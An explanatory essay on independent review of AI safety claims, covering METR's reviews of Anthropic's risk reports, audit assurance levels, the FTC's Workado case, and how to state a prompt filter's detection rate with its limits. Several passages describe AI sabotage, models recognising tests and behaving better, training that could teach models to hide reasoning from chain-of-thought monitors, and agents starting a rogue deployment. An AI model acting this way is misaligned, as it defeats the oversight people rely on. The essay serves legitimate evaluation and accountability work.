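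METR, a research group that studies what AI systems can do without human help, has published several detailed reviews of this kind. They assess Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Safety tools are only one part of that argument. Anthropic's tools include monitors that watch its models at work and software that scans training tasks for bad incentives.

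### Three reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) are both about sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as hiding weaknesses in code, that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is about the danger that a model could take over scientific research.

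| Review | What METR received | METR's overall view | Redactions in Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal critique of it, sample test data, answers to a checklist, and an interview with one employee | Agreed that the risk was low | Small, marked where they occurred, and justified |
| March 2026: Opus 4.6 | The full report, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Five, all reasonable, though part of one passage could have been public |
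| May 2026: research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | An internal critique, the questions from a staff survey, some monitoring results, and material from the previous review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate | None for METR to assess |

METR rated each major claim on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and how far it agreed with the claim. It called an issue "critical" if the issue would make it reject the main conclusion, and it found no critical issues in any of the three reviews. But in the February version of the Opus 4.6 review, METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims it rated, though it did not disagree outright with any of them.

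METR uses the label "adequacy of information" to mean that a company has explained its evidence clearly, not that the evidence is strong enough. This is why the updated May review rates the information "sufficient" even though it finds that the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion.

In the pilot, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about what Opus 4 could hide. METR thought the model could in theory pursue harmful goals through "instinctual" reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, though it considered this unlikely. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. In the Opus 4.6 review, the main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's tests would detect bad behaviour, partly because the model might recognise them. METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the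 model's abilities. Although a prompt filter can't recognise a test, a monitor's measured performance depends on whether the model it watches behaves the same way in tests and in use.

### What METR said about redactions

For both sabotage reports, METR considered how much text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons for removing it were right, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was fair, and whether the removed text mattered to METR's own disagreements. The last question is the most useful to the public because the answer shows whether the removed text could change the result.

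In the pilot, the redactions that mattered to METR's assessment covered differences between models, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep these details private. But METR couldn't verify the estimate directly, so the public knows that Anthropic provided one but not whether it is correct.

A check on redactions covers only what was originally in the report. Anthropic privately gave METR other information that was never in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published it. The section that METR reviewed in May had no redactions but relied heavily on unpublished evidence, so readers can't assume that an unredacted section shows them all the evidence.

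### Answers that changed the assessment

The pilot shows why access is valuable. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and a monitor will then miss them. METR asked Anthropic about this kind of training, and Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised its report.

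METR could find this mistake without the training logs because it asked a precise question and the company looked for the answer. This works only if the company investigates honestly. To check the company's answers independently, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't confirm a long checklist about how a company trains and tests its models.

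METR tries to tell readers when its conclusions depend on private information. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR marked three issues as "resolved by private correspondence". It also noted when private information had made an issue less serious. Readers can see that METR changed its mind, but they often can't see the facts that persuaded it.

One of these issues concerns a safety tool, Anthropic's scan of its training tasks for incentives that could teach a model to seek power. METR first considered the published information about the scan a significant problem, but downgraded the problem to minor after Anthropic shared more results. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. A developer who published per-item records would have disclosed these failures from the start. METR recommends using several different language models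 for scans like this, ideally with people checking their judgements. The review doesn't give a detection rate for the scan.

Private information can also make a reviewer more suspicious. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its own test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

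METR wrote separate reviews of two drafts of the Opus 4.6 report, the original of 11 February and a revision of 3 March. After the revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. The model had not changed, so the higher rating reflects improvements to the report. METR recommends the February review because it assesses what Anthropic originally submitted. If a developer publishes only the final review, readers cannot see how much the reviewer had to correct.

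### A survey with a missing answer

The May review shows how checking an argument differs from checking the data. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the tests to measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

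Five of the employees had originally answered differently. Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. In its earlier review, METR criticised this procedure but repeated that all five had changed their answers. METR later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

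The error affected one answer out of 16 and wouldn't have changed the conclusion. But METR passed it on despite reading the report closely and doubting the follow-up procedure, because the error was in the data, not the reasoning. Even in May, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A similar mistake in the invented filter's test would be counting a timeout as a correct block. A reviewer could find that in the per-item records, but not in the report, however well argued.

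The survey's wording was also a problem. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic wanted to use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and METR thought this might have influenced them. METR also objected to the argument, because a model could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it.

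METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from months of public use isn't available when a model is released. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A company could truthfully write "METR agrees that the risk is very low", but readers would wrongly assume that METR had found the company's evidence convincing.

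### From a risk argument to a claim about a tool

Anthropic couldn't use these reviews to claim that its monitors catch a particular share of bad behaviour. In the pilot, METR asked for evidence of the monitors' accuracy and received some. It considered testing the monitors on its own collection of examples of AI agents misbehaving, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. METR instead recommended that Anthropic test them on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had identified. The public review contains no detection rate or false positive rate.

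A tool's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. A monitor that detects 96% of the harmful actions it sees, but sees only a random 10% of all actions, would catch 9.6% of harmful actions. A reviewer with confidential access can ask about coverage, which a test on stored examples can't reveal.

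Reviewers who depend on a company's answers are also unlikely to find a fault that the company hasn't noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about a later risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. METR's May review isn't evidence for or against that classifier, because METR didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Someone who saw only that METR had reviewed "the February risk report" might assume that the review covered those sections.

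A reviewer who read the developer's safety argument for the invented filter could conclude that the filter probably reduces harm for a certain customer. To support the 96% figure, the reviewer would also have to check a sample of the labels and either run the filter or examine the records. The reviewer should state in the report which of these steps they took.

### Three purposes of outside assessment

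The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, distinguishes three purposes of third-party assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, robustness means testing the system by different methods, and supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum wrote about AI models, but its categories also work for a filter:

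| Purpose | What an outsider could do for the invented filter | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication testing | Run the 500 harmful prompts again | Whether they represent real attacks |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Examine the templates, labels and scoring rules | Whether the software followed the rules |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Check whether the evidence supports the claim that the filter is safe to rely on | Whether the documents describe the filter that customers use |
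| Robustness | Write new prompts, or try to get past the filter | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Supplementation | Help the developer write prompts about chemistry | Whether the developer's conclusions are right |

METR's reviews of Anthropic were mostly holistic reviews. The Frontier Model Forum says holistic reviews can find faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it actually works, and reviewers who do no testing may miss new ways around its protections.

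Developers could easily present supplementation as independent review. A chemist who helps write the filter's test prompts probably improves them, but hasn't checked the 96% figure by doing so. "Tested with outside experts" could describe any row of the table, so readers should ask who chose the method and who drew the conclusion.

The Forum's members are the companies that outsiders would assess, and this may affect its advice on access. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", although it accepts that independent testing usually needs more hands-on access than a review of documents does. If the company defines that minimum, it could leave out the logs in which a reviewer would find a problem.

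### An assessment that METR built itself

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, combines results from METR's own tests with public and confidential evidence, rather than starting from a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI.

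METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between mid-February and mid-March 2026, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. METR didn't need a company to make this argument first, so it could investigate questions that a company might have preferred to leave out of its own report.

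The companies couldn't veto the public report, but the terms gave them other kinds of influence. A reader's comment below METR's summary lists several, and METR's own text mostly confirms them:

| The reader's comment | METR's own account |
|---|---|
| Companies could leave silently at any time | They could leave silently until they approved the use of their non-public information |
| METR had a high bar for challenging redactions | Confirmed. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
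| METR left out unflattering claims to protect its relationships | It left some out when they were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant, and says that working relationships affected its judgement calls |

Letting companies withdraw silently creates the same problem as letting a developer run 20 tests and publish one. Readers know which four companies finished, but not whether a fifth withdrew when its findings looked bad. The report is therefore weaker evidence about the industry than about those four companies.

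The redaction rule is less worrying for METR's main conclusions, because METR states that its report contains everything important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR alone decided what was important. It acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and those details might have mattered to a reader with a different question, such as how well a particular monitor works.

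### Four levels of assurance

An outside review can range from reading a few documents to inspecting a company for years. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
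|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Test the system from outside and read selected documents, relying heavily on the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Rerun some of the company's tests, interview staff, and check that the tested system is the one in use | Problems in parts they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
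| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Examine anything they choose and monitor the company continuously | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and judged the two higher levels not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

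METR's reviews of Anthropic are closest to AAL-1 because they depended heavily on the company's answers. They have some features of AAL-2, such as access to an unredacted safety argument, but METR didn't rerun Anthropic's tests as part of the reviews.

The levels apply to whole companies because an accurate audit of one part can mislead readers about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". One cause is configuration drift, when a company changes a system after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter's threshold or replacing a safety classifier. Another is "portfolio blindness", when auditors examine a company's best-behaved product and readers assume the others are just as good.

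A reviewer might test version 2.1 of a filter at a threshold of 0.7, while the largest customer uses 0.9. A small filter company couldn't afford a million-dollar audit of everything it does, but it could have the reviewer do two inexpensive AAL-2 checks: comparing the tested version and settings with those in customers' systems, and rerunning the test. At 40 milliseconds per prompt, 500 prompts would take 20 seconds.

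Checking the labels takes longer, so the reviewer would probably check only a sample. Suppose the reviewer picks 50 of the 500 harmful prompts at random and agrees with every label. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 27 of the 500 could still be mislabeled, which is more than the 20 prompts the filter missed. The reviewer could truthfully write "We checked a sample of the labels and found no errors", but readers would need the sample size to judge how many errors might remain.

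### Payment, selection and control over publication

A company that pays for a review, chooses the reviewer and can stop publication has three ways to influence what the public reads. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR has removed the first by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them. This access is valuable, and a company could withdraw it. Of the 22 risk assessments METR lists, 19 were partnerships with companies. The other three, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

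At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors' funding to come from a source other than the company being audited. At lower levels, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Selection matters even when reviewers aren't paid, because a company can choose not to have a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post on the August 2026 report, thezvi writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, could have requested an external review but hadn't. Anthropic had let METR review earlier reports, but that doesn't mean outsiders checked this one.

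Anthropic's control over the publication of METR's reviews has varied. In the pilot, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and asked for no changes. For the two 2026 reviews, it could also veto publication. It didn't, though METR reworded its description of one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about the model's training. METR wants to limit future checks to redactions.

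A veto affects readers even if a company never uses it, because they see only the published reviews and can't tell whether others were blocked. Under the agreement for the 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. A filter company that wants a credible review could announce the reviewer and the scope at the start, and promise to publish the result whatever it is.

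Despite these compromises, access that comes with conditions can be worth accepting. Without it, METR would not have learned about the training that could have weakened Anthropic's monitors, the failures of the scan, or the missing survey answer. In May, METR also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic still had the power to stop publication. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have allowed a review that rejected its main conclusion, since METR has agreed with that conclusion each time.

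The reader who commented on METR's summary argued that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. That seems right while access is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues want to change the incentive by having auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under METR's pilot terms, a company could leave without the public knowing. Even without new rules, a reviewer could ask for terms that make any withdrawal public, although fewer companies might take part.

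### Certification and legal duties

Even a good review isn't a certificate of safety. Before February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described the science as too young for certification. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and said it was far from finding all the abilities a determined user might draw out of a model. Later sources suggest that the problem remains. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still considered their two highest levels infeasible, and the Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. A narrow claim about a filter, such as its detection rate on a fixed set of prompts, is much easier to verify than the safety of a general-purpose model. But verifying that claim wouldn't justify calling the filter "certified safe", because attackers aren't limited to those prompts.

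According to Brundage and colleagues, outside reviewers get most of their access through individually negotiated contracts. The laws they mention include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are aimed at developers of large AI models rather than companies that sell only a filter. Their own proposal would cover a filter inside a frontier company's system, but not the same filter from a separate supplier. They also suggest that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, and this approach would work for safety tools too. A hospital buying the invented filter could require in the contract that an outside reviewer test the version and threshold the hospital will use.

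## How should the limits of a claim be stated?

A hospital's contract can specify which version and threshold of a filter an outsider has to test, but most people learn about a filter only from a sentence on a website. That sentence should include the limits of the evidence.

There is little official guidance on how to state the limits of a claim. In early 2026, NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network that builds on NIST's draft, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. But it sets a good example of how to state a scope, because it specifies that it excludes safeguard tests, even automated refusal tests. It also lists other documents to consult for tests of AI agents.

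### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text. The company claimed on its website that the detector could distinguish human from AI-generated text with 98.3% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

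According to the complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind its detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on several kinds of text and put the results online:

| Result | What it measures | Type of text |
|---|---|---|
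| 98.3% | Accuracy | Academic |
| 74.5% | Accuracy (the best result) | Non-academic, some by people and some by AI |
| 53.2% | Detection rate | Non-academic, all by AI |

Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing and other everyday writing, but the 98.3% figure it used was for academic text. It also advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on text from ChatGPT. The figure may well have been right for research abstracts. The claim failed because it didn't say what kind of text the figure applied to, and the students' weaker results were already public.

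The FTC was also careless about the limits of a figure in its own press release, which calls 53% an "accuracy rate" and quotes an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% is a detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the detector flagged. A coin toss would flag about half of those texts, but also about half of the human ones. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, and half the texts in it were by people, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, though it missed nearly half of the AI-written ones.

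The final order dates from 28 August 2025, according to the law firm FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the terms set out in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The order binds only Workado and covers only detectors of AI-generated content. But the law behind it bans deceptive commercial practices in general, so an American company that sells a prompt filter could face a similar complaint.

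### Seven parts of a bounded claim

A bounded claim includes enough detail for a reader to notice when it doesn't apply. It has seven parts:

| Part | Entry for the invented filter |
|---|---|
| Tool version and settings | Version 2.1, threshold 0.7, with no model behind the filter |
| Population of inputs | Ten variants of each of 50 English templates, and 1,000 harmless English requests |
| Comparison | None |
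| Metric and its uncertainty | Detection rate and false positive rate, each with a 95% interval |
| Who ran the test | The developer, who also wrote and labelled the harmful prompts |
| What the test left out | Other languages, attackers who adapt, and the answers of a model |
| What would void the result | A new version or threshold, or 25 or more wrong labels among the harmful prompts |

The four-part scope statement proposed for conference papers overlaps with this list but omits the comparison, the tester and the event that would void the result.

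The entry for the comparison can be "None", which is better than a bad comparison. Two tools aren't necessarily comparable because they went through the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues say that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Protect AI's detector, for example, scored zero on JBB-Behaviors when tested on something it wasn't built to find. Before comparing the invented filter with a rival, the developer should confirm that the rival is meant to block the same prompts, and set both filters to similar false positive rates.

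A new release or the discovery of labeling errors can void a result, but the developer should respond differently to each. When the developer releases version 2.2, the old result is still true of version 2.1, so the developer only has to stop using it for the current product. If outsiders find many wrong labels, the result was never right, and the developer should publish a correction.

The limit of 25 labels is a choice, based on how many wrong labels would matter to customers who had planned for a 2% false positive rate. If 25 of the 480 blocked prompts turned out to be harmless, the filter would have refused 45 of 1,025 harmless prompts, and its false positive rate would rise from 2% to 4.4%.

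### Rewriting "stops 96% of attacks"

The developer can now repair the headline one step at a time:

1. **Name the tool.** "Version 2.1, at a threshold of 0.7, stops 96% of attacks." Customers can now check whether they have the product that the developer tested.
2. **Say what the developer counted.** "Version 2.1, at a threshold of 0.7, blocked 480 of 500 harmful test prompts." The word "stops" is a promise about the future and implies that the filter prevented harm. The test measured neither.
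3. **Describe the prompts.** Adding "ten variants of each of 50 English templates" prevents readers from imagining 500 separate attacks.
4. **Add the uncertainty and the false alarms.** The interval has to allow for the similarity between variants. Without the false positive rate, readers can't rule out that the filter blocks nearly everything.
5. **Say who ran the test.** Readers should know that the developer wrote the questions and marked the answers.
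6. **List the gaps and the conditions for withdrawal.** These should be specific enough for someone else to check.

The full version could then read:

> In our own test, version 2.1 of the filter, at a threshold of 0.7, blocked 480 of 500 harmful English prompts (96%). We wrote ten variants of each of 50 prompt templates and labelled them ourselves. For templates like these, the 95% interval for the block rate is about 90% to 98.5%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between variants. The filter also refused 20 of 1,000 harmless English requests (2%, interval 1.3% to 3.1%). Nobody outside the company has repeated the test, and we have not compared the filter with others. We did not test other languages, attackers who reword blocked prompts, or the answers of any model behind the filter. The figures do not apply to other versions or thresholds. We will withdraw them if outside labellers find that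 25 or more of the harmful prompts were harmless.

Before publishing this, the developer should replace the assumed correlation with a measured one.

A paragraph of that length is too long for an advertisement. A shorter version could be "Version 2.1 blocked 480 of 500 harmful prompts that we wrote ourselves, and refused 20 of 1,000 harmless ones", with a link to the rest. This omits the interval and the threshold but keeps "that we wrote ourselves", which is probably the limit customers are least likely to guess.

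### From a score to an ability, and from an ability to safety

The rewritten claim describes only a score, but customers want to know whether the filter can recognise attacks and whether it will make their own system safer. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, offers a way to keep these claims apart, which is to establish exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

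Readers first decide whether the claim is about a construct, such as intelligence, or a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy. They then state the claim explicitly, look for evidence, and judge whether the evidence supports it. In the brief's example, good arithmetic may support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but is unlikely to support the claim that the model is intelligent.

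The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Stanford HAI makes this point about GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. Better questions wouldn't solve the problem if companies kept drawing conclusions that the questions don't support.

The brief focuses on the capabilities of AI models, though it says the framework also works for claims about risks. Its three questions apply unchanged to a filter. The share of the 500 prompts that the filter blocked is a criterion, at least once people agree on the labels. Safety and the ability to recognise harmful requests are constructs.

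A filter's score reflects its ability to recognize harmful prompts only if it blocked the test prompts because they were harmful, not because of their style or topic. Prompts from new sources and harmless prompts similar in style and topic can be used to test this.

A filter's ability to block harmful requests isn't enough to show that a system is safe in use. Reviewers also need to know how many of those requests the model would refuse anyway, whether attackers can reach the model by another route, such as an uploaded file that the filter doesn't check, and what happens to people whose harmless requests the filter refuses.

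Three stronger claims show what each inference would need:

| Stronger claim | Inference | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 2.1 blocks at least 90% of harmful English prompts that other people write" | Score to ability | Unrelated prompts from several outside sources, independent labels, and a 95% interval that stays above 90% |
| "Few expert attackers can get past version 2.1 in a day" | Score to ability | Separate attempts by dozens of experts who can reword their prompts, and the same attack on a filter known to be weak |
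| "The filter makes this hospital's chatbot safe enough for patients" | Ability to safety in use | A stated limit on acceptable harm, the chatbot's answers with the filter on and off, the refusal rate for real medical questions, and monitoring after launch |

The claim about other people's prompts is probably the easiest to support. If the filter blocked 96 of 100 unrelated prompts, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be just over 90%. Finding prompts that represent what other people write would be harder than collecting 100 of them. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a statistical method for estimating how well a model would do beyond the questions in a benchmark, and applies it to 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method also estimates how hard each question is, and a filter's developer could do the same for each template. But no statistical method can make 50 templates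 represent kinds of attack they don't include.

For the claim about experts, each person's day of attempts counts as one trial. If none of 30 experts got through, the success rate among similar experts could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

No test of the filter alone could support the claim about the hospital. The hospital also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which can't be measured.

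### A protocol that refuses to give a score

Software can stop some claims before publication. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a protocol from September for systems whose behaviour determines what evaluators can observe. If a system never enters a certain situation, its records can't show whether the part that handles that situation works. Similarly, a developer can't estimate a filter's detection rate from a log of blocked prompts alone, because the log leaves out the harmful prompts that got through.

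Zhu and Chang tested their protocol on a simulated system with 24 components under three levels of demand, which gives 72 combinations. For each one, they had 15 batches of records from normal operation. The protocol has three rules:

- **Refuse.** The software gives no score for a combination unless at least 14 of its 15 batches contain 12 or more relevant observations. When it compares current records with the normal ones, both have to meet this minimum in the same batches. Otherwise each set could have 14 good batches but only 13 in common.
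- **Decompose.** The software reports separately whether the test ran properly, how often it raised false alarms, how much of the system it covered, and whether each hypothesis held. There is no overall pass or fail. Beside each kind of result, a ledger lists a "forbidden inference", such as treating a completed run as a scientific success.
- **Refresh.** If current conditions no longer resemble the normal records, the software asks for new ones. It doesn't report this change as a fault.

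The software excluded 17 of the 72 combinations from scoring at the first check and one more at the second. Zhu and Chang want evaluators to publish all of these totals, since a result for 54 combinations is not evidence about the other 18. The filter's developer could adopt a similar rule and withhold the detection rate for any attack type with fewer than, say, 20 templates.

The simulation also shows why "harmless" isn't a precise description of a test population. The change detector had learned what was normal at the middle level of demand. On records with no faults, it raised no alarms in the 15 batches from that level and 29 in the 30 batches from the other two levels, where conditions really had changed. Counting those 29 as false alarms gives a rate of 64% across all 45 batches, but that rate depends on the mix of demand levels in the test. A prompt filter's false positive rate likewise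 depends on the kind of harmless traffic it is tested on.

Zhu and Chang state what their protocol can't judge. They set its limits for one simulator and warn against copying them to other systems. They didn't test whether the protocol can locate a fault or whether new records would fix an outdated comparison. They also warn that refusals may be concentrated in rarely used parts of a system, so problems that affect only a few people could go unexamined.

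The software's "SAFETY CONFIRMED" label could mislead readers. None of the 20 components in the false alarm test produced a lasting false alarm, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate at 13.9%. The software applies the label because this bound is below the preset limit of 20%. The paper explains that the label doesn't mean zero false alarms, but someone who saw only the label would probably take it to mean much more than a false alarm rate below 20%.

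### A gate that counts the evidence

Verì (2026), in *Relic and Gumi*, describes a simpler kind of check. Gumi is a companion chatbot that remembers its users, and Relic is the software that controls what it may remember and say. Neither is a safety tool in the sense of a filter, although Relic includes some safety controls. Before anyone makes a broad claim about the system, a program called an evidence sufficiency gate looks for seven things:

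- a controlled benchmark
- output from live language models
- ratings by people, with a measure of their agreement
- a review by experts who try to make the chatbot overstep its non-clinical role
- a longer trial with users
- a usability study with researchers
- records of the software in operation, which can come from a simulated connection

If any of these is missing or below its minimum, the program returns an error code and blocks the claim. Three of the seven currently pass. Verì also ran a month-long pilot with himself and someone he knew, but it was too small to count as the longer trial. He could have raised the total by lowering the minimum, and he deserves credit for not doing so.

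The three items that pass are weaker evidence than they seem. The benchmark uses prewritten mock responses, and the operating records come from a simulated connection. Only the 60 outputs from live models show how a real model behaved. A scoring program first marked 87% of those outputs as failures, but it had wrongly counted differences in punctuation. The corrected figure was 30%.

The gate isn't designed to catch that sort of mistake. Verì says that it checks the form of the evidence and whether it meets the minimums he set, but can't determine whether a test measures the right thing, whether he recruited participants properly, or whether the system is safe or effective. He also notes that he wrote the gate himself and that it isn't independent validation. Even if all seven items were present, the gate would not allow a claim of medical benefit.

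A gate like this would have helped the invented filter's developer. The claim-to-artifact map had no file for "stops 96% of attacks", so a program could have blocked the web page from being published. It could also reject any claim missing one of the seven parts. It couldn't check whether the developer and the customer mean the same thing by "harmful prompt", and it wouldn't stop a salesperson from using the old headline in an email.

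### How auditors word an opinion

Auditors have had to state limited conclusions for much longer than AI developers have. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial results, such as whether a company complies with a law. It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they state the conclusion positively, with words such as "In our opinion". For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk, and write only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a significant error.

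The standard also has wording for results that are bad or incomplete. The right-hand column adapts each form to the filter:

| Conclusion | When auditors use it | Possible wording for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | They have enough evidence for a positive opinion | "In our opinion, the statement that version 2.1 blocked 480 of 500 harmful test prompts is fairly stated." |
| Limited assurance | They have done less work and found no significant error | "We reran the script and checked 50 labels. Nothing has come to our attention that suggests the statement is wrong." |
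| Qualified | A problem or gap matters but doesn't affect the whole statement | "Except for the labels of the 20 missed prompts, which we could not check, the statement is fairly stated." |
| Adverse | Errors are serious and widespread | "The statement does not fairly present the results." |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could affect the whole statement | "We did not receive the per-item records, so we express no conclusion." |

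A limited assurance conclusion is easy to misread, because a reviewer who has hardly looked can truthfully report that nothing came to their attention. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to summarise their work and to state that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. It also suggests that they list some of the usual checks they didn't do. Someone who reviews a filter informally has no such obligations, so readers should look for a summary of the work before relying on the conclusion.

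The standard warns that vague wording can mislead, and gives the example of work performed "by reference to ISAE 3000". A filter company's claim that its product was "tested in line with NIST guidance" would be similarly vague, because it doesn't tell readers which practices the company followed. The standard also notes that a past assessment of a company's internal controls may not apply to later periods, because conditions change. Similarly, a filter's past test results may not apply after attackers change their methods.

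An audit opinion is a professional's judgement about whether the developer reported the filter's detection rate fairly. The IAASB says that the level of assurance usually can't be quantified, so "reasonable assurance" isn't a probability and doesn't mean 95% certainty. The filter's 95% interval describes the chance variation in the detection rate, and a claim can include this interval without an audit opinion, or the reverse.

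Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI auditors should use this standard instead of inventing their own. His company, BABL AI, does auditing, so he has an interest in the answer. He points out that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates stay within a stated tolerance. Similarly, a reviewer can check the claim "The filter blocked 480 of 500 test prompts" but not "The filter is safe".

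Brown also describes the standard's shortcomings. The European Commission used it as a model for audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Audit firms could check whether a platform had followed its procedures, but they largely lacked criteria for judging how its algorithms behaved. There is also no settled number of outputs an auditor has to examine when a system's answers vary. The standard therefore gives a filter's reviewer a good way to word a conclusion, but the reviewer still has to decide what to test and how much testing is enough.

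### Do disclaimers inform anyone?

A sceptic could object that these limits mainly protect the developer. A company can add a page of warnings to any product and point to the relevant line when something goes wrong, while customers remember the 96% figure.

*Relic and Gumi* states many times, in slightly different words, that it doesn't establish safety, effectiveness or readiness for use. This is true, but readers learn nothing new from it after the first time. They learn more from the fact that the pilot had two participants, one of whom was the author. They can also download a specific version of the code, run the gate, and confirm that four of the seven items are missing.

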